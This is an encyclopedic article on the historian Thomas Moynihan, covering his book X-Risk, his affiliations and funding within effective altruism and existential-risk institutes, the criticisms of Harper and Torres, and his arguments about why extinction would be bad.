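# Thomas Moynihan and longtermism: his ties to effective altruism and existential risk research

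## Moynihan's book and his posts at existential risk institutes

Thomas Moynihan is a British historian of ideas who studies how people came to think about human extinction. His best-known book, *X-Risk: How Humanity Discovered Its Own Extinction* (2020), traces the idea from the ancient Greeks to present-day science. Since his doctorate he has mostly worked at or around a few institutes that study threats to humanity's survival, chiefly the Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) in Oxford and the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) in Cambridge. Several people around those institutes built effective altruism and longtermism, so Moynihan has often worked among the people whose ideas he writes about.

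Effective altruism is a movement of people who use evidence and reasoning to find the ways of doing the most good, and then act on them. In *Future of Humanity Institute 2005-2024*, the FHI researcher Sandberg (2024) credited the philosophers Toby Ord and William MacAskill with drawing the movement's theory together in Oxford. In an early paper, Ord compared health programmes for people in poor countries and found that their cost-effectiveness varied by many orders of magnitude, so a funder who chose carelessly could lose 99% of the good the money might have done.

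MacAskill defines longtermism as the view that one of today's key moral priorities is to make the long-term future go better. A stronger version makes it *the* key priority. The usual argument is that future people matter as much as people alive now, that there may be far more of them, and that present actions can change how their lives go, or whether they live at all. Someone can be an effective altruist without accepting longtermism, for instance by giving only to malaria charities.

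An existential risk is a risk of human extinction or of a permanent, drastic loss of humanity's potential. A permanent worldwide tyranny would count even if it killed nobody. Nick Bostrom, the philosopher who founded FHI, set out the idea in a 2002 paper. Moynihan's histories are mostly about extinction, although the abstract of his doctoral thesis uses the terms extinction and existential risk almost interchangeably.

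### The argument of *X-Risk*

In the book, Moynihan asks why almost nobody worried about human extinction for most of recorded history. His answer is based on the principle of plenitude, the old assumption that whatever can happen will happen, so that nothing, including humanity, is lost for good. In a 2021 podcast interview with 80,000 Hours, *Tom Moynihan on why prior generations missed some of the biggest priorities*, he distinguished this basic assumption from two stronger versions. One adds that whatever can happen will happen reliably and repeatedly, and the strongest holds that everything possible is happening now and always will be.

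Plenitude can be used to argue that the human race will never disappear for good. If "possible" just means "happens at some point in time", then humans are possible because they exist now, and they will exist again after any catastrophe, however long the gap. On Moynihan's reading, Aristotle argued in the same way from the past. If a species could vanish for ever, it would already have done so in the endless past, yet the world is full of species, so they must be imperishable.

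Christian writers usually tied plenitude to the claim that the world holds as many good things as it can. Moynihan thinks the conclusion about extinction never needed that premise, since pagan authors who were fairly indifferent to humanity's worth also expected humanity to return. His best example is the Roman poet Lucretius, a materialist who wrote that the world was ageing and would one day fall apart, which sounds modern. But Lucretius also held that no kind of creature has a last member, and that other worlds have peoples of their own. Moynihan concludes that the decline of religion, a more familiar explanation, may have been necessary for the modern idea of extinction but could not have produced it alone.

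In *Existential risk and human extinction*, Moynihan (2020) traces the idea of human extinction to a group of new sciences during the Enlightenment. Geology revealed the planet's violent past. Demography treated humanity as a single, precarious biological species, and probability theory gave people a way to reckon with remote hazards. By the 1770s, some were calculating the odds of a comet strike. People could now conceive of humanity ending permanently, with no divine judgement to give that end a meaning.

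In an interview from about the time the book came out, Moynihan divided the whole story into four phases:

- **Indestructible value**, from prehistory to the 1600s. People could not conceive of a world without minds like theirs, because they took moral order to be part of the structure of the cosmos.
- **Cosmic nonchalance**, from the 1600s to the 1800s. Astronomers accepted that whole planets could perish, but assumed that humans, or beings much like them, lived elsewhere or would arise again. The loss of the Earth therefore did not matter much.
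- **Cosmic loneliness**, from the 1800s to 1950. The suspicion grew that most of the universe is empty. The English philosopher William Godwin was disturbed by the asteroid belt, which astronomers then took for the wreck of a planet, since he had supposed that God left no region unpeopled.
- **Astronomical value**, since 1950. If this corner of the universe is barren, then humanity could make a real difference to how much value the universe contains, by surviving and spreading outwards.

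The boundaries between these phases are looser than their dates imply. Moynihan says many Victorians were still unconcerned about extinction, but now because they expected evolution to replace humanity with something better. The belief that other planets were crowded with life also lasted into the late 1800s, well into the lonely phase. The Enlightenment made permanent extinction thinkable to some people, but most of them still didn't worry about it. Policymakers took up the issue only with the hydrogen bomb.

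Moynihan's evidence consists of many quotations, mostly from European authors, and he grants that the written record is as patchy as the fossil record. When 80,000 Hours asked what would disprove his thesis, he cited the biologist J.B.S. Haldane's answer to the same question about evolution, a Precambrian rabbit. His equivalent was an author from 300 BC with as much insight into humanity's future as Toby Ord. The thesis passes that test far too easily, as he half admitted, because an ancient writer who clearly described permanent extinction would damage it even with far less detail than Ord. Later in the interview he came closer to this test, saying he did not expect the scientific idea of extinction to turn up on another continent in 3000 BC.

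### From Oxford to the Future of Humanity Institute

*X-Risk* grew out of Moynihan's doctorate at Oriel College, Oxford. He began work on the subject in 2012, years before any longtermist organisation paid him. He had studied English at Oxford as an undergraduate, specialised in the history of ideas, and found a doctoral supervisor with the same specialism. His thesis, *The intellectual discovery of human extinction* (Moynihan, 2019), already contained the core of the book. In it, he argued that research on existential risk continues the Enlightenment's project of taking responsibility for oneself, with Immanuel Kant as a central figure.

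The year of Moynihan's doctorate is uncertain. Rob Wiblin, who conducted the 80,000 Hours interview, gave 2018, but the thesis is dated 2019. The gap may just be the delay between finishing the thesis and depositing it. No record of who funded the doctorate has been found.

Moynihan then applied for more than 30 posts, heard back from about five, and got five rejections. He told Wiblin that he was "quite close to giving up on the whole academia thing" when paid work for FHI came up, and he attributed his staying in research largely to luck.

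FHI was a research group in Oxford's Faculty of Philosophy, founded by Bostrom in 2005. Ord wrote *The Precipice* (2020) there, and FHI also counts *Moral Uncertainty* (2020), by MacAskill, Ord and Krister Bykvist, among its books. Sandberg recalls that the group had about 40 staff at its peak, just before the pandemic.

Moynihan was a research contractor rather than a full member of FHI's staff. FHI supervised his contract, and the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative (BERI) paid him. BERI is an American non-profit that gives university groups money and services that their own universities are slow to provide. BERI's *Mission* (2021) lists both FHI and CSER among its partners. The amount it paid Moynihan is not on record.

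This roundabout arrangement was likely meant to avoid a hiring freeze. The Future of Humanity Institute said in its closing statement that the Faculty of Philosophy froze hiring and fundraising from 2020, which is about when Moynihan's contract first appears. A contractor on an outside payroll would have been exempt. But nobody involved has given that as the reason, and BERI made similar arrangements for other groups.

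Larger donors funded BERI. Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism and now called Coefficient Giving, gave BERI $100,000 for general support, in addition to a grant in January 2020. According to Sandberg, it was also FHI's most important funder, with grants of £1.6 million in 2017 and £13.3 million in 2018. These grants show that the whole field relied on few funders, but they don't show that Open Philanthropy's money reached Moynihan.

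For FHI, he was making a flow chart, meant for effective altruists and existential risk researchers, of the separate historical insights that went into the discovery of existential risk. He was also planning a large book, with the working title *The Genesis of the High-Stakes Worldview*, about why longtermism appeared now and not in, say, the 1500s.

During the same period he was a research associate at St Benet's Hall, a small hall of Oxford University. CSER's later biography gives the title as Visiting Research Associate in History. The post was probably unpaid, since he named only BERI when Wiblin asked who funded his work. No start or end date for the post has been found, nor any link between the hall and Ord, MacAskill or Bostrom.

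The FHI contract is a little easier to date. Moynihan already had the BERI money when he had just finished *X-Risk*, and Righetti and Moorhouse (2021), in *Thomas Moynihan on the history of existential risk*, still introduced him as working with FHI. That podcast appearance prompted Wiblin to invite him. The contract's end date is missing, but its last mention came about three years before FHI closed on 16 April 2024. The Faculty had decided in late 2023 not to renew the remaining staff contracts.

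### A bridge grant and the Forethought Foundation

By the summer of 2021 Moynihan needed money for the new book. The Long-Term Future Fund's payout report, *July 2021* (Bergal, Habryka and colleagues 2021), records a grant to him of $27,819 for six months' salary, just under 3% of what the fund paid out in that round. The fund belongs to EA Funds, a grant-making body of the effective altruism movement. The grant was meant to support him until he received one from another funder, whom the report does not name.

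Asya Bergal, who chaired the fund, explained the decision by writing that books can help build a movement and bring longtermist ideas further into the mainstream. Bergal was unsure how well this one would do, but expected it to appeal to educated readers and help longtermism seem worth taking seriously.

That is an awkward reason for funding a history, because a historian who found that longtermism arose from muddle or fashion would not serve it. Nothing suggests that the fund asked for particular conclusions, and Moynihan had worked out the main lines of *X-Risk* before he had any backer in the movement. His second book is more open to this concern, because longtermist money supported it almost from the start. When Wiblin raised the general worry with him in 2021, Moynihan agreed that sympathy for the movement could bias his work. He added that he had begun for other reasons and came to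 accept its principles late.

He also held a fellowship at the Forethought Foundation for Global Priorities Research. It is the worst documented of his posts, with the dates, stipend and supervisor all missing. According to the EA Forum's *Forethought Foundation* entry, MacAskill founded it in 2018 as part of the Centre for Effective Altruism, and it shut in 2024. In March 2022 its main research areas were longtermism, the mitigation of global catastrophic risks and ways of affecting the long-run future, so a history of longtermist thought would have fitted well. The foundation could have been the unnamed funder whose support the 2021 grant was a bridge to, but the only evidence is that the timing fits.

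The name can cause confusion because MacAskill now works at Forethought Research, a separate, later organisation that he co-founded. Forethought's *William MacAskill* page also lists him as a co-founder of the Centre for Effective Altruism, the Global Priorities Institute, the giving pledge organisation Giving What We Can, and 80,000 Hours. So Moynihan gave the fullest account of his career in an interview with another organisation that MacAskill co-founded.

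### Cambridge, Antikythera and the position in 2026

Moynihan's next post was at CSER, at Cambridge University. CSER opened in 2012 with considerable help from Oxford, and FHI's administrator, Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, became its founding executive director. Sandberg calls FHI and CSER sibling institutes that shared a core focus but developed separately. Bostrom is linked to CSER through this connection between the institutes.

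Moynihan was first a Visiting Researcher at CSER, a title given on The New Centre's *Thomas Moynihan* page, which also lists an earlier book, *Spinal Catastrophism* (2019). He then became a Research Affiliate, the title on CSER's own *Thomas Moynihan* page. Neither page is dated or mentions a salary or supervisor. Such posts are often unpaid, so he may have gained standing and colleagues from CSER more than income.

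His description of the book project had changed by then. According to his CSER biography, he is writing about how people slowly realised that present actions and accidents can scar the entire future of life on Earth, through climate disruption, resource depletion or mass extinction. The book now centres on contingency, the dependence of an outcome on events that could have gone otherwise, and covers the planet and the course of evolution as well as human affairs. In 2021 he had called the planned book a work on longtermism, but the biography does not use the word. The omission may mean little, since the biography is only a paragraph long.

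Moynihan's latest affiliation is with Antikythera, a think tank at the Berggruen Institute. Big Think's *Thomas Moynihan* page lists him as an Affiliate Researcher there while he keeps his affiliation at CSER. Antikythera has no evident tie to Ord, MacAskill or Bostrom. There is no record of what it pays him, if anything, or what he is to produce for it.

The Big Think biography, also undated, is the best available source for his affiliations in 2026. It describes him as currently affiliated with CSER and Antikythera. No dated record from 2026 found so far confirms either affiliation or shows who now pays for his work.

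## How longtermists use his history, and what critics say

Longtermists have engaged with Moynihan's history mainly by interviewing him. The newsletter Anti-Apocalyptus interviewed him around the time *X-Risk* came out, and the podcasts Hear This Idea and 80,000 Hours followed in 2021. An invitation shows only that the hosts found him interesting, whereas endorsement is stronger evidence of influence, and citation in someone else's argument is stronger still.

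In their article on the Hear This Idea interview, Righetti and Moorhouse concluded that history like Moynihan's can "buttress and inspire contemporary social movements", and they took many of their facts and quotations from his book. On the EA Forum, the user finm, evidently Moorhouse, called the history of ideas "underrated in the EA context". A topic page there lists the book and the interview as reading, and another user posted *My notes on a very rational end of the world*, which mostly transcribes the first chapter. Rob Wiblin of 80,000 Hours had doubted that people ever believed in plenitude, but said the sheer number of quotations in the book eventually persuaded him.

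It is unclear whether Ord cites or thanks Moynihan in *The Precipice*, or whether MacAskill does in *What We Owe the Future* (2022). Ord's book appeared in March 2020, before *X-Risk*, so Ord could have drawn only on Moynihan's thesis, articles or conversation. Ord's historical argument also covers a much shorter period than Moynihan's and doesn't depend on Aristotle. Ord (2020) argues that existential risk was a highly influential idea in the twentieth century, but that people discussed it under the heading of nuclear war and the conversation faded with the Cold War. Ord concludes that the subject can rouse both elites and the public.

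The influence Moynihan himself describes is Ord's on him. In the book, he called the old worldview one of "indestructible value". Ord pointed out that this name covers the belief that value can't be lost but not the belief that nobody can increase it. Moynihan has since tried "invariable value" instead.

### Apocalypse and extinction

Some critics regard existential risk as the latest version of the old habit of predicting the end of the world. As Righetti and Moorhouse describe the charge, it repackages ancient wisdom in modern terms to attract money and attention. Moynihan answers that apocalypse and extinction are "false friends", the linguists' term for words that look alike in two languages but differ in meaning.

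Moynihan contrasts apocalypse with extinction in a slogan: "apocalypse secures a sense of an ending, extinction anticipates the ending of sense". In the Christian story, the end of the world completes a moral order. God separates the good souls from the bad, the purpose of history becomes clear, and conscious life continues in another realm. After extinction, the physical universe continues without any humans to pursue what is right.

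Nobody can prevent a Judgement Day that God has ordained, and believers have no reason to want to, since they expect good to win. But extinction might be an avoidable accident, so people can forecast it, correct their forecasts and perhaps stop it. Moynihan separates forecasts from prophecies because prophets don't allow for their own mistakes.

Moynihan overstates the contrast when he says nothing is at stake in an apocalypse, because a medieval Christian could face an eternity in hell. Believers did trust that good would finally win in the universe as a whole, and his argument depends only on that narrower point.

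When Anti-Apocalyptus asked what relation religious apocalypse has to existential risk, Moynihan replied, "To be blunt, none." He was less absolute in 2021, when he told 80,000 Hours that people imagining the end of the world have long been drawn to fire and ice, and that people tend to think they live in the most important time. One chronicle from the 1400s, meant to cover all of history, left readers four blank pages for everything still to come.

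He also brought up Aztec mythology, in which the present world is the fifth and possibly the last, and survives only while people make sacrifices to the gods. This is close to the idea of a permanent end that human action could delay. Moynihan replies that he knows of no earlier tradition that combines all three parts of the modern idea: humanity ends for good, its end has no meaning, and the universe continues without it.

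Moynihan has a good case that existential risk is a new idea, but this doesn't refute the charge of doom-mongering, which may be about people's temperaments rather than their concepts. The same anxious person might have feared Judgement Day in one century and an engineered pandemic in another. Only evidence about such pandemics can show whether fearing them is reasonable, and a history of ideas doesn't supply that evidence.

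### Hidden assumptions and history as a career

Bostrom's term "crucial consideration" means a piece of knowledge that would overturn one's priorities rather than just adjust them. Moynihan explains it with Bostrom's example of someone lost in the woods who finds out that the compass is broken, and so no longer has a reason to follow the route it gave.

Belief in plenitude kept people from noticing a consideration of this kind. However clever or kind they were, they had no reason to protect humanity's prospects if they expected every loss to be made good. This explanation appeals to longtermists because it shows why earlier generations didn't share their priorities without implying that they were stupid. Wiblin noticed that the explanation was convenient for him.

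He also suggested a plainer one, that ancient societies changed too slowly to give people much reason to imagine lasting progress. Moynihan agreed, and added that nobody had watched a species go extinct either. But Moynihan often looks for evidence that people couldn't have had an idea, not just that they didn't. This stronger claim is harder to prove, because quotations are better evidence of what people thought than of what they couldn't have thought.

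Moynihan's best example of a hidden assumption in modern science comes from geology. Charles Lyell, a nineteenth-century geologist who greatly influenced Darwin, wanted scientists to explain the past only through causes they could still observe. He also thought every loss in the Earth's history must balance out, so he expected iguanodons to reappear one day. In Moynihan's account, this preference for a steady, balanced Earth delayed the understanding of mass extinctions by about a century. Opinion changed after 1980, when Luis and Walter Alvarez found a layer of iridium, a metal rare in the Earth's crust, dating from the death of the dinosaurs. They argued that it came from an impact.

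Some of the geologists involved also studied how Lyell's doctrine had gained its authority, and Moynihan thinks their histories helped end its dominance. This is his clearest example of intellectual history being useful in practice, although the iridium evidence surely did more to discredit the doctrine.

Knowing that earlier people had false assumptions doesn't show which of ours are false. Moynihan thought it almost impossible to be specific, but as a rule of thumb he suggested distrusting arguments that take a principle from a field where it works and apply it somewhere else. Wiblin thinks some people with scientific training make Lyell's mistake when they tell him that nobody can study the probability of nuclear war because it has never happened.

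Moynihan's case for history as a career for effective altruists depends on the hope of finding more such considerations. Longtermists already use historical ideas such as the hinge of history, the idea that the present is an exceptionally influential time for the whole future. Few historians share the movement's aims, so he saw value in effective altruists joining the profession. He suggested several questions for them:

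- What makes a society extend moral concern to outsiders, often long after a few individuals first argued for it?
- Why did China, for all its technical lead, not have a scientific revolution?
- How have values or institutions become locked in?
- Which inventions appeared independently in several cultures, and which only once?

He took the last question from the researcher Karim Jebari. The answer affects how bad a collapse of civilisation would be, because survivors might never repeat an invention that people had made only once.

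In his 80,000 Hours interview, Moynihan advised against the career for anyone who wants to be sure of having an impact, because jobs are scarce and a researcher can't tell in advance which inquiries will produce anything useful. He thought economic history and the history of technology had been more dependable. A commenter on the EA Forum later reposted this part of the interview, including the caveats.

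### Haldane and the record of forecasts

Moynihan's history also gives longtermists predecessors. In 2021 he called Haldane, the biologist whose Precambrian rabbit he borrowed, a "godfather of longtermism in a sense". In *The Last Judgment* (1927), Haldane imagined humans evolving into new forms, settling other planets and spreading across the galaxy. He put the galaxy's lifetime at 80 trillion years and noted that there were other galaxies too. Moynihan had found no earlier proposal to settle the whole galaxy.

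In the same text, Haldane put the first flight to the Moon about 8 million years in the future, but it happened 42 years later. He worried about tiny meteorites and how a rocket would slow down on arrival, and he expected the inhabitants of Mars to be hostile.

Another of Haldane's mistakes matters more for existential risk. In an essay that Moynihan dates once to 1927 and once to 1932, Haldane argued that natural disasters were unlikely to finish humanity off, because it had already survived so long. He thought people should worry instead about human aggression and technology, and most existential risk researchers today agree. But he took comfort because he thought only atomic energy could destroy civilisation everywhere. He considered its release "wildly unlikely", but the physicist Leo Szilard conceived of the nuclear chain reaction in 1933.

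Cases like these made Moynihan cautious about AI timelines, or forecasts of when AI will reach a given level of ability. He told 80,000 Hours in 2021 that the track record was so bad that "it's good to err on the side of caution". Wiblin took this as advice to spread probability very widely, with some on the current decade, some on the next and some on a century away. Moynihan offered no timeline of his own.

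Haldane's example is weak evidence for a general rule, since Moynihan chose him for the size of his errors. Those errors also run in one direction, as Haldane twice thought a technology was remote when it was fairly close. Wilbur Wright made the same mistake when he guessed that powered flight was at least 50 years away, two years before he achieved it. Such cases are a good reason not to dismiss a technology as distant, but they are poor evidence of how often enthusiasts expect one too soon.

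Forecasts of humanity's future have gone wrong in other ways. Lord Kelvin estimated that the Earth would stay habitable for about 6 million more years, but after Arthur Eddington suggested that nuclear fusion might power the Sun, estimates rose to a trillion. The astronomer Wilhelm Olbers calculated that a comet would pass close to the Earth every 4,000 years on average and hit it every 220 million. Many readers mistook these averages for predictions of exactly when a comet would come. The Russian writer Vladimir Odoevsky set a story in the year when he thought the next one was due.

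Moynihan thinks early estimates of catastrophe stayed poor because scientists made them in passing, so nobody corrected them. Such estimates are now the main subject of papers, and other researchers can criticise them. That should help, although researchers can check a comet forecast by counting comets and have much less evidence for judging forecasts of a disaster that has never happened.

### What Harper and Torres object to

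Haldane has a very different role in *Elites Against Extinction*, Tyler Harper's 2021 review of *X-Risk* for the *Los Angeles Review of Books*. Harper, who was then teaching environmental studies at Bates College, reported that the word "eugenics" never appears in the book. He argues that supporters of eugenics, the movement to improve humanity by controlling who had children, were among the keenest early students of human extinction.

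Harper gives Darwin a central part in the story, arguing that Darwin's account of extinction as an ordinary result of slow change allowed people to see it as a long-term risk and plan against it. Many British intellectuals then decided that the greatest danger to humanity was its own biological decline. In *Daedalus* (1923), Haldane imagined that ectogenesis, the growing of embryos outside the womb, had saved civilisation from "the greater fertility of the less desirable members of the population". According to Harper, Moynihan presents ectogenesis as a forerunner of radical feminism and leaves out its eugenic purpose.

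This is a serious gap. Moynihan has said more than once that Victorians worried less about extinction than about humanity degenerating into something worse. Eugenicists promised to prevent that degeneration, so the missing history belongs in this part of his account.

Harper is less convincing about Moynihan's motives. He calls the omission "obviously intentional" without evidence of intent, and he treats the book's praise of "bioenhancement" as a clear wish to rehabilitate eugenics. Someone could favour enhancements that adults choose for themselves and still oppose any control over who has children, and Harper doesn't show that Moynihan supports anything beyond such voluntary enhancements.

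Harper also finds the book far too optimistic about technology, and sees in it the same faith that drives the space-minded billionaires Moynihan had mocked in the *Guardian* that July. But he calls the aim of preventing extinction "laudable", and remembers Moynihan from a panel as thoughtful and modest. He points out that some eugenicists had good intentions too. Haldane was a committed anti-imperialist, and the biologist Julian Huxley spoke out against the Nazi programme.

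Moynihan could reply with an argument he made to Anti-Apocalyptus before the review. He granted that Enlightenment thinkers had often extended their universal ideals only to certain groups, with "tragic and criminal" results, but said these failures did not discredit the ideals. He could likewise say that eugenics does not discredit the wish to protect humanity's future, though he would have to discuss eugenics to make that argument.

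Émile P. Torres, a philosopher and critic of longtermism, has written a book-length rival history, *Human Extinction* (2023). *Ripples on the Great Sea of Life*, a chapter Torres wrote with the CSER researcher SJ Beard, traces the idea of naturalistic human extinction, meaning extinction without any divine plan, to the later nineteenth century. Moynihan dates it about a hundred years earlier, so both accounts treat the idea as modern.

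The early texts support Moynihan's earlier date. In *The Last Man* (1826), Mary Shelley had a pandemic kill off humanity while the rest of nature carried on. Around the same time, the Italian writer Giacomo Leopardi imagined rivers still flowing after people had gone. Moynihan also borrows a caution from palaeontologists, who don't assume that the oldest fossil found so far is the first of its kind, so further research is more likely to move the date earlier than later. Someone who prefers the later date could answer that a few writers don't amount to a tradition, and Moynihan accepts that most people in that period were not worried.

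The disagreement matters because the starting date affects which intellectual tradition the idea of existential risk is linked to. Dating it to the 1770s ties it to Enlightenment reason, while dating it a century later places it in the age of Darwin and the early eugenicists.

Torres objects much more strongly to what longtermists do with such ideas. In an article for *Current Affairs*, Torres wrote that Bostrom's philosophy "contains all the ingredients necessary for a genocidal catastrophe". Harper thought this a stretch and called the article "rather hyperbolic". Even if Torres were right about Bostrom's philosophy, Moynihan's account of the past could still be right.

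Moynihan made his fullest replies to criticism in the 80,000 Hours interview, about six months after the book came out and before Harper's review. One was the Precambrian rabbit test, his challenge to find an ancient author as insightful as Ord. The test doesn't address Harper's complaint, which is about what people did with the idea of extinction once they had it.

He also admitted that there was "probably a lot of Eurocentrism" in the book, because he had relied on scholarship in English. He later learned that the Mohists, a school of ancient Chinese philosophers, held an impartial ethic far earlier than he had expected. After what he called a cursory look, he thought they still relied on heaven to ensure that good would win in the end, which would be consistent with his thesis. Until he or someone else has looked more thoroughly, the claim that nobody before modernity could conceive of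 human extinction is well supported for Europe at most.

Some historians try to undermine present beliefs by exposing their irrational origins. Moynihan, who supports the movement whose history he writes, instead looks for real gains in insight. He agreed that this approach can produce a "triumphalist narrative" and advised listeners to distrust intellectual history as much as they distrust moral philosophy. Wiblin expected outside critics to hold Moynihan to account, and Harper later tried to do roughly that.

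### Whether a pedigree can justify a priority

Moynihan told Anti-Apocalyptus that history is an argument for doing something in the present, and he doesn't claim that his own is neutral. He said it offers a "novel argument" for taking existential risk seriously. In his view, anyone who takes the Enlightenment's project of self-responsibility far enough will notice that humanity could be lost. He concludes that people were "historically bound" to become concerned about extinction, so the concern is not a passing fad.

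This fairly answers the charge of "fad", because the concern has developed over some 250 years, but it isn't a reason to rank extinction above other problems. Eugenics had a similarly impressive pedigree. Its supporters drew on the best new biology and also believed that humanity was finally taking charge of its own fate. Huxley wrote that man could become "the conscious trustee of Evolution". If that pedigree doesn't vindicate eugenics, the one Moynihan traces can't vindicate existential risk research. Harper's history can't refute the research either, because eugenicists' past worries about extinction don't make an asteroid any less dangerous.

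The words "historically bound" are also odd coming from Moynihan, who criticises the Victorians for believing in inevitable progress and stresses how easily history could have gone otherwise.

He made a more modest argument to 80,000 Hours. Wiblin had complained that people dismiss fears about new technology because such fears are old. For example, the story of the sorcerer's apprentice, who starts a magic process he can't stop, goes back to a Greek satire from about AD 150. Wiblin said an idea might keep coming back because of a common bias or because it is wise, and that you can't tell which from its age alone.

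In reply, Moynihan cited a theory, which he attributed to Pascal Boyer, that ideas spread easily when they break a single ordinary expectation, as a talking tree does. Ideas that break many expectations are much harder to arrive at and to pass on. A clay figure that comes to life and attacks its maker makes a simple, memorable myth, but the modern theory of superintelligent machines took much difficult work. An idea that people reached only slowly, through many dependent steps, is less likely to be one of the mind's default mistakes.

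The slow discovery of an idea is weak evidence that it is true. Lyell's steady Earth and the eternal universe that the astronomer Fred Hoyle defended into the 1960s also came from long scientific work, and both were wrong. A longtermist who wants to move money from fighting malaria to preventing extinction still has to show how likely the disasters are and what anyone can do about them.

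## His view of the value of the long-term future

Besides writing history, Moynihan argues that extinction would be bad, and his arguments have changed since *X-Risk* came out. In 2020 he argued mainly from the nature of duty, and by 2021 from the welfare of all sentient beings. His latest work is about irreversible acts.

### The imperative behind all imperatives

In his 2020 interview with Anti-Apocalyptus, Moynihan argued roughly as follows:

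1. Every duty, whatever it demands, needs beings who can recognise it and act on it.
2. Earlier moral thinkers took the existence of such beings for granted.
3. People have since learned that these beings could die out for good, at least in this part of the universe.
4. The primary duty is therefore to protect their existence, because every other duty depends on it.

He called the duty to preserve beings who can understand moral rules "the imperative behind all imperatives". He compared older moral systems to classical mechanics, which still works in its own domain although physicists now treat it as part of a wider theory. A rule against lying would likewise still apply, but within this wider duty.

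The argument is attractive because it seems to suit any moral theory. Kantians and utilitarians disagree about what people ought to do, but on either view there must be people to do it. The argument also doesn't require an estimate of how many people will live in the future or how happy they will be.

But a duty can need someone to bear it without requiring that such a person always exist. Anyone who makes a promise ought to keep it, but this gives nobody a reason to ensure that there will always be people to make promises. If humanity died out, the absence of people to make new promises would not break any promise. Most everyday duties work like this, since they cover how whoever exists should behave but not whether anyone should exist.

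Moynihan's argument is stronger if people have a duty to pursue a long-term goal. In an undated essay for the magazine *TANK*, he cites Kant's view that people must not only maintain humanity but also work towards its "greater perfection". That would take many generations, so a Kantian has a reason to want more of them. Someone whose only goal is to reduce suffering might not, because a painless extinction would achieve that goal. The argument therefore depends on which goals people have a duty to pursue, so it isn't neutral between moral theories after all.

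A precondition also doesn't have to be the most important thing. Nobody can carry out any duty without breathing, but people sometimes rightly give up their lives for others.

### Keeping history going

Moynihan gave Anti-Apocalyptus a second argument, based on option value, the value of keeping choices open. He credited Bostrom with the term. Humans know they can be wrong, and they correct their beliefs and pass the corrections on. They can't yet know how much good they are capable of, so he thought it "brash" to let history end before they find out. People who work on other causes deal with problems they already recognise, while preventing extinction also protects "the causes that we can't even yet imagine".

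History gives some reason to expect more moral discoveries. Around 1800 the theologian William Paley defended mosquitoes and mice, arguing that they kept up the amount of sentient life where there were no people. The poet Alexander Pope thought it a mercy that nobody knows when the Earth will end, and compared humanity to a lamb licking the hand of its slaughterer. Moynihan told 80,000 Hours that rejecting such ideas is undeniably a gain in insight. In a May 2025 interview with Radio New Zealand, he said that votes for women, civil rights and LGBT rights would all have seemed impossible 200 years ago.

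His *TANK* essay also draws on the philosopher Derek Parfit, who in 1984 compared peace, a nuclear war that kills 99% of people, and one that kills everybody. Parfit thought the difference between the two wars was greater than that between peace and the smaller war. He noted that civilisation is only a few thousand years old and that the Earth could stay habitable for another billion years. He also thought non-religious ethics had barely begun. Moynihan takes this to mean the future could hold forms of justice that nobody can conceive of today.

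The argument from option value is stronger than the one from duty because it assumes less. It requires only that later generations will be better placed to judge what is good and to act on it, not that the future will be good. An ordinary option can't hurt its holder, who is free not to use it, but future people may lack that freedom if they inherit bad values or institutions that they can't change. The argument therefore supports protecting people's ability to correct mistakes, which survival alone doesn't guarantee.

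In a Cold War dispute in 1958, Bertrand Russell argued that a worldwide communist tyranny would be better than a nuclear war that killed everyone, because tyrannies can be reversed and extinction can't. His argument works only if the tyranny could end. The philosopher Sidney Hook objected to the idea that we owe anything to unborn people, saying it treated them as millions of souls waiting to be born. If there were such souls, Hook added, they might "become embodied elsewhere".

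Moynihan answers that caring about future generations is less like theology than trusting in another home for human values. But Hook's remark about souls reads like a joke at Russell's expense. The serious question is how anyone can wrong people who will never exist, so Moynihan needs to explain why losing the future is bad even if it wrongs no particular person.

### Making value or finding it

Moynihan's *X-Risk* is inconsistent about the nature of value. In some places it treats value as existing whether or not anyone recognises it, and in others as something humans give to an indifferent universe. When Rob Wiblin raised this for 80,000 Hours in 2021, Moynihan agreed that the two views were in tension and said he had overemphasised humans as the makers of value.

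If humans create all value, it is unclear why their disappearance would matter, since nobody would be left for whom anything was good or bad. Moynihan called this an "Epicurean" problem, after the ancient philosopher Epicurus, who taught that death is nothing to the dead.

One could reply that people care about what happens after their deaths, which is why they write wills, and that they can judge today that a universe without people would be worse. But then the badness of extinction depends on what living people happen to care about. Moynihan said that commenters on his online articles often call extinction a good thing. If people simply create value, it is hard to say what those commenters have got wrong.

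He traced the problem to his reading of the German Enlightenment. Kant wanted people to test every claim by reason instead of accepting it from tradition, nature or whoever held power. To people rejecting those authorities, humanity could easily seem to be inventing its own values. Moynihan thinks this helped lead Kant to believe that only humans matter, and that cruelty to animals is wrong only because it might degrade the people who commit it. He called that view "kind of ridiculous".

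By 2021 Moynihan had read more of Henry Sidgwick, the Victorian utilitarian who assessed goodness from "the point of view of the universe", and had come to think that moral agents discover what is valuable. In his view, the first humans didn't know what was valuable, and later ones learned by reasoning, gathering evidence and correcting their errors. "That can look like a making, but I think ultimately it's a finding," he said. His reason was that moral opinion seems to be converging on impartial value, which counts the same whoever has it and whenever they live.

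Agreement among thinkers is limited evidence that they have discovered a truth. It is weak evidence when they are European philosophers who had read one another, and stronger if the Mohists in China reached an impartial ethic on their own. People can also agree on a mistake. By Moynihan's own account, almost everyone in the West believed in plenitude for some two thousand years.

The other part of his repair came from conversations with Ord, who stressed the difference between moral agents and moral patients. Moral agents can reason about what is right and act on it. Moral patients are beings whose welfare matters, whether or not they can reason about morality. Many animals are patients without being agents, so a world without humans would still contain value. But nature would create that value only "haphazardly and blindly", with no moral agents to work out where it comes from and try to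 produce more.

This also fixes the argument from duty. Moral agents should continue to exist because there will still be animals, and perhaps other beings, that only moral agents can deliberately help. But then how bad extinction would be depends on how humans would use their powers. The eighteenth-century naturalist Buffon celebrated the killing-off of wild species as part of beautifying the Earth, a vision Moynihan finds troubling. A critic could say that moral agency has so far been bad for animals. Moynihan could best reply by appealing to option value, since people can learn to treat animals better, while animals left alone can't reform nature.

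His *TANK* essay doesn't fully settle the matter. He grants that humans may not be the only valuable things and calls them the only known "evaluators", which fits the 2021 view, but he also describes value as "something artfully made by humans". He may only mean that people bring about good things, not that they decide what is good. Even that reading would leave out the value in animals' lives, which humans mostly didn't make.

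### From postmodernism to Sidgwick

Moynihan at first had little faith in moral progress. Around 2011 he held what he calls a postmodernist outlook, which he had learned in his part of the humanities. His teachers assigned him Jacques Derrida, the French philosopher of deconstruction, instead of analytic philosophers. Students were expected to pull apart the great Enlightenment texts, so he had to read them, and he found Kant "far more coherent than Foucault". He also came to think that the constraints of rigorous argument let people think more widely.

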